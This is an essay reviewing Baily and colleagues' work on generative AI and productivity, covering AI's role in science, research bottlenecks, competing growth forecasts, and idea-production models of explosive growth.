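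Results like this bear on a deeper doubt that Baily and colleagues raise about AI's ability to do science. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on the board game Othello without giving it the rules. It played appropriately even in positions absent from its training data, and they concluded that it had formed an internal model of the game. Critics replied that it was using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb that happen to work. Baily and colleagues consider the dispute crucial because stating a fundamental law requires a model of the structure behind it. They suggest that the limitation may come from training, since people learn science from textbooks that set out its laws, while most of the text that models learn from does not argue from those laws.

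Success in mathematics makes it harder to dismiss these systems as collections of rules of thumb, because no training text contains the answer to an open question. It is weaker evidence that they can discover laws of nature, because a physicist has to infer a law from incomplete and noisy observations, whereas a mathematical answer follows from given definitions. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at this kind of inference. After a few signals inside a model had proved useless, it concluded that there were no useful signals to find, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

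But a research tool does not need to understand anything. The microscope contained no theory of the cell, and machine learning can predict how an alloy will behave without producing a law of metals. The dispute over whether AI understands therefore matters much more to whether it can replace scientists than to whether it can help them. Baily and colleagues (2026) come close to this view when they treat the question as one of how widely AI will apply in research.

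### Why might laboratories, trials and products be different?

Mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, often by computer. AI can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, since failed attempts use only computation. The score of a training run is almost as easy to obtain, but it varies somewhat at random, so the models in Epoch AI's test could improve their scores without improving their methods. A chemist, however, has to make the compound, a drug company has to wait to see whether patients recover, and a manufacturer has to find out whether customers will buy the product. Each failure takes time and money, and the result may still be ambiguous.

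How easily work can be checked also affects what AI becomes good at. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, so it can practise most on tasks where a computer can check for success. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a program able to judge research reliably could bring quick progress. It is unclear whether the AI reviewers in their study could do this, because they never accepted the agents' two papers in their final form, but both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected a good one too.

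Published test scores have a similar bias, because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used the standards they apply to staff to grade models on their organisation's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models averaged 65%, which is impressive for such varied work but leaves a lot for the staff to do.

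As a hypothetical example, suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of desk work (reading, analysis and design) and eight years of laboratory work and trials. If AI made the desk work, the part it does best, ten times faster, the project would take 8.2 years, a saving of only 18%. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would still take eight years.

AI could get round this limit by improving the choice of experiments. If one drug candidate in ten survives its trials, and AI helps chemists choose so well that two in ten survive, a company needs half as many trials for each successful drug, even though no trial runs faster. Cockburn and colleagues expected this kind of benefit from earlier forms of AI, which help most where the search for a solution takes a lot of labour and each further attempt is expensive. Good digital twins would help in the same way, by ruling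 out bad candidates before anyone makes them. Showing that a twin predicts what happens in a real body or factory still requires, at least at first, the slow experiments it is meant to replace.

A successful experiment doesn't raise output per hour until a firm uses its results. Baily and colleagues point out that running studies is only part of a scientist's job, which also includes recruiting collaborators, training students, winning support from institutions and turning results into practical applications. The statistical result from Pennsylvania took 90 minutes, but before it can affect productivity, other statisticians have to work out what it means for the standard method, programmers have to change the software that geneticists use, and a company has to develop a treatment from a gene that the geneticists would otherwise have missed.

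## How much growth does the paper predict, and could growth become explosive?

Baily and colleagues give no figure for growth. In the September 2025 version of their paper, they expect a "noteworthy contribution" to the level of labour productivity, but they see a wide plausible range for both the size of the gain and how long it will take. The only forecast they cite, in a footnote, is from Goldman Sachs analysts, who expect generative AI eventually to raise US labour productivity by 15%. That gain would add 1.4 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years, but only 0.35 points over forty.

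The wording became bolder in 2026. In the 2025 abstract, the evidence is an encouraging sign that generative AI "will raise the level of productivity". In the abstract of their article for the *International Productivity Monitor*, Baily and colleagues say that adoption will lead to "higher labour productivity growth in the future". In a short article from the same year, they predict a "sustained positive impact on productivity" over a lengthy period. These versions are consistent, because even a one-time rise in the level of productivity raises growth while it is under way. But readers could easily take the later abstracts to mean that growth will be lastingly higher, and Baily and colleagues had found little new evidence for that. In the conclusion of the *Monitor* article, they still forecast only a "noteworthy increase" in productivity, with a wide range for its size and timing.

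### Higher growth than what?

Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to make growth higher than it would otherwise be, but this may only offset the fading contribution of earlier digital technology. For example, if earlier digital technology contributes 0.5 percentage points of 1.5% annual growth and that contribution falls to zero, an equal contribution from generative AI would only keep growth at 1.5%.

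American history suggests that this is a serious possibility. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Timothy Taylor quotes Charles Jones of Stanford on the technologies Americans adopted during that time, which included electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of these were general-purpose technologies, and many also made research more productive, yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate. Perhaps it took all of them to keep growth at 2%. If so, generative AI could be both a dynamo and a microscope without raising the growth rate.

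A steady average can still include long booms, however. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, puts the boost from past general-purpose technologies at 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two. He also shows that forecasts now depend heavily on the choice of baseline, because US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. A forecaster who takes 2.2% as normal will expect 0.7 points more growth than one who takes 1.5%, even if they agree about AI. That difference is at least as large as several forecasts of AI's whole contribution.

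### Why do the forecasts differ so much?

Baily had given numerical estimates two years earlier. In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) assumed that generative AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive over a decade or two, and that cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy's value added. Multiplying the two gives an 18% rise in the level of productivity. They also expected AI to speed up later growth, because cognitive workers produce the innovations that raise productivity. If AI made those workers 20% more productive, they argued, productivity growth would rise by a fifth, from 2% to 2.4%, "in perpetuity".

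Their chart is more optimistic than this example. It starts from growth of 1.5% a year, adds the 18% over ten years, and adds a full percentage point a year for faster innovation. Output per hour nearly doubles in twenty years. The example assumed that AI makes innovators 20% more productive; by the same reasoning, the extra point would require 67%. Growth in the first decade would be about 4.2% a year, well above the nearly 3% that Syverson gives for the boom of 1995–2004. The authors meant the chart as an illustration, but it is much less cautious than the 2025 paper.

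Daron Acemoglu of MIT used the same kind of multiplication in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) but predicted a much smaller gain. He estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for only about 5% of the economy's work, and that it would cut the cost of that work by about a seventh. That would raise total factor productivity by less than 1% over the decade, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. His cost savings are about half the gain that Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed, but his share of affected work is less than a tenth of theirs, so most of the disagreement is about adoption. He based the savings on early experiments with chatbots and assistants, before programmers had coding agents, so that part of his estimate now looks low. He also left out any transformation of science, which he did not expect within ten years.

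Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026).

The newest forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the full working paper, the median respondent in every group expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically assume 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The respondents expected AI to become much more capable by 2030, but they did not expect it to transform growth.

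| Forecast | What it measures | Added to annual growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity over ten years | under 0.1 points | AI profitably affects about 5% of work |
| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity over ten years | 0.7 points | Acemoglu's method with different inputs |
| Forecasting Research Institute | US output | 0.5 to 0.8 points | Median opinion of each group |
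| Syverson, past booms | Labour productivity over a decade or two | 1 to 1.5 points | AI repeats earlier general-purpose technologies |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Labour productivity, first ten years of their chart | about 2.7 points | AI affects 60% of work and speeds up innovation |

The rows measure different things, so they are not strictly comparable, but the differences in definition are much too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom rows.

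### How long does a better research tool raise growth?

The phrase "in perpetuity" in the 2023 essay contains a strong assumption about research. Economists make such assumptions explicit with an idea-production function, and a simple one is:

growth rate of A = a × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of productivity, and S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The small a is research efficiency, or how much growth a unit of effort produces at a given level of productivity. β (beta) sets how fast ideas get harder to find as productivity rises. They don't get harder if β is zero, but if β is 3, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much research once productivity has doubled.

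A β near 3 fits American data. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found, for example, that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti use that paper's estimates in their model, where they correspond to a β of 3.

If β is 3 and research effort grows by 3% a year, productivity growth settles at 1%, the rate at which the extra effort exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If a new tool then doubles research efficiency, growth jumps to 2% but starts to fall immediately, because researchers also get through the easier ideas sooner.

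| Years since the tool arrived | 0 | 10 | 23 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth per year | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Productivity above its old path | 0% | 8% | 14% | 21% | 25% |

*Calculated from the equation; not a forecast for AI.*

Productivity ends up 26% above its old path (the cube root of 2 is 1.26), and growth returns to 1%. A microscope that researchers adopt once therefore has only a level effect, which takes most of a century to arrive. The doubling of growth would be permanent only if β were zero. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's second channel requires a β of zero, but the evidence of Bloom and his co-authors is against it.

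Research efficiency would have to keep rising by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, to hold growth at 2%. This makes the 2025 paper's classification of generative AI as both a dynamo and a microscope more important than Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto claim. A microscope that keeps improving, as a dynamo does, could raise growth for as long as the improvement lasts. But if it merely replaced earlier research tools that had stopped improving, growth would stay the same, which is the baseline problem again.

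### What would make growth explosive?

So far people have supplied the research effort, so it has been limited by the number of people. If AI systems did the research, effort would depend on the number of computers and the quality of their software, and new ideas could improve both. Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by 30% a year or more, which would double it in less than three years.

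If the stock of computers is fixed and a 1% rise in productivity also makes them 1% better at research, S rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). If β is 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time productivity quadruples, so growth accelerates without limit. If β is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If β is 3, the growth rate falls to a quarter of its previous level every time productivity doubles, so growth fades out even though humans aren't slowing it down.

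Society could also spend some of its extra output on more computers, which would make it easier for growth to accelerate. Growth accelerates when a 1% rise in productivity increases research effort by more than β per cent. If the stock of computers also rose by 1% for every 1% rise in productivity, research effort would rise by 2%. In this simple version, growth would therefore accelerate at any β below 2, but not at a β of 3.

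Jones and Tonetti built a fuller model, in which machines gradually take over tasks in research and ordinary production, and each new idea makes machines better at the tasks they already do. They combine these feedbacks into a single number. Growth explodes if that number is above 1 and eventually settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. They calculated it for two scenarios, both with a β of 3.

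In the first case, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business. A 1% increase in ideas makes machines about 4% more productive at a task, and the feedback number is 0.95. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second case, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. A 1% increase in ideas makes machines about 10% more productive, and the feedback number is 2.06. Growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that nothing in the equations stops growth from accelerating.

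Jones and Tonetti regard these two versions as extremes. The American economy isn't following the faster one, since growth in that simulation begins at 4.2% in 2020, about twice what Syverson measured for recent years. The inputs are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate, task by task, how quickly machines had taken over work since 1950, a measurement they call "heroic". The first feedback number is so close to 1 that a modest error could move even the historical pattern into the explosive range.

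### Can a few slow tasks hold everything back?

Even in the faster version, the explosion takes about forty years, because slow tasks limit what fast ones can achieve, as clinical trials do in drug research. If 20% of research time cannot be sped up, making the other 80% ten times faster makes the whole project 3.6 times faster. Making it a hundred times faster makes the project 4.8 times faster, and no improvement can take the project past five times its original speed. In the equation above, a fivefold rise in research efficiency would lift growth from 1% to 5% at first, but growth would eventually return to 1%, leaving productivity 71% higher than it would otherwise have been.

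Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the general argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth could explode if AI took over all of production and research, but that otherwise the tasks that are hard to improve would hold it back. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" and calculate how much they limit output. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If AI produced unlimited free software, output would rise by only about 1%, because people would soon want more of everything else. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which they value at a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19%.

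These results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes tasks poor substitutes. At 0.75, free cognitive work would more than triple output. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two camps disagree largely because economists think weak links seriously limit growth.

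The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that the limit on acceleration rises as more tasks are automated. If 20% of research time isn't sped up, research can become at most five times faster. At 10% the maximum is ten times, and at 1% it is a hundred, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. This is why Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find it hard to imagine full automation without explosive growth. They consider slow automation one of the better objections, but point out that it requires a large gap in computing power and data between the AI that first speeds up growth and the AI that can do everything. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive even with bottlenecks, if automation advances quickly enough.

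Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also focuses on speed. It expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. It could, but the poor results of research agents and the slowness of laboratory work favour Jones. For growth to reach 30%, nearly all such weak links would have to disappear within fourteen years.

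### Does the framework leave out the most important case?

An AI that could do every task people do is usually called artificial general intelligence. In a box in the 2025 paper, Baily and colleagues call demonstrating that it is feasible "not a particularly interesting exercise for economists", because a technology affects productivity only when it is worth its cost. They point out that turning lead into gold is technically possible, but it isn't worth the cost. They also distrust forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, expected machines that could perform every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. They contrast the 2024 predictions of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all expected general intelligence by 2026 at the latest, with Yann LeCun's suggestion that it may never come.

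They are right that their conclusion does not depend on it, since neither electricity nor the microscope did anyone's thinking. Their point about cost is also good, but it is a reason to include costs in the analysis, not to leave the subject out. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task only when a machine is cheaper than a worker, and the model can still produce anything from a slight acceleration to explosive growth.

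The omission matters because explosive growth depends on whether AI can take over nearly all the tasks in research and production, including the hardest. Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes all left the inventing to people, so none is a precedent for a technology that replaces human inventors. In 2023, Baily and his co-authors wrote that machines able to replace labour across a wide range of tasks might bring a growth "take-off" while the value of human work declined. In the 2025 paper, he and his new co-authors call the range of plausible outcomes wide, but they do not say whether it includes a take-off.
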